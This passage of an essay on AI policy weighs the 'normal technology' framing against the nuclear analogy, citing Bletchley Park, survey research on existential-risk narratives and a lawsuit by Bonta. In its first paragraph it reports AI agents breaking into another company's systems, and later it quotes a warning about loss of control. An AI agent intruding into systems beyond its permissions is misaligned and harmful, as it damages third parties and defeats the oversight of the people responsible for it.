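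Calling AI a "normal" technology also leaves out some risks. The blogger oliviahelens argues in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that people like the idea because they want it to be true, and that it understates how different AI may be. The July attack supports part of this criticism. Organisations that are slow to adopt AI can delay its benefits, but AI can still harm organisations that have not adopted it, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A policy of resilience would also probably leave businesses and the public with at least some of the cost of protecting themselves from unsafe experiments, which Bonta writes they should not have to bear.

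### The case for keeping the nuclear comparison

Defenders of the nuclear analogy reply that without it, governments might have ignored catastrophic risk altogether. In May 2023, several hundred researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Six months later, 28 countries and the EU discussed the most serious risks at Bletchley Park in England. By September 2026, Brookings, a mainstream think tank, was asking its scholars about the subject in *Is the AI existential threat real*. The analogy was not the only reason for this attention, because officials had also just seen from ChatGPT and GPT-4 how quickly the technology was improving. But it gave them a familiar example of a danger that governments have to prepare for before it happens, and consumer law offers few such examples.

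Some evidence also suggests that worrying about catastrophe does not make people worry less about other risks. *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms*, by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025), reports three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about AI as a threat to humanity's survival became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation.

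Governments have tighter limits than survey respondents, because money a regulator spends on bioweapons experts cannot also pay for experts in chatbots and children. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on freedom of speech. The new label appears to have narrowed the institute's agenda. But the change also came three days after the US vice president, JD Vance, attacked European AI regulation at a summit in Paris, and Britain wanted good relations with the new administration.

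The two kinds of concern can support each other. Bonta's lawsuit relies on ordinary laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance, but he quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI employees about "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" to explain why the court should act quickly.
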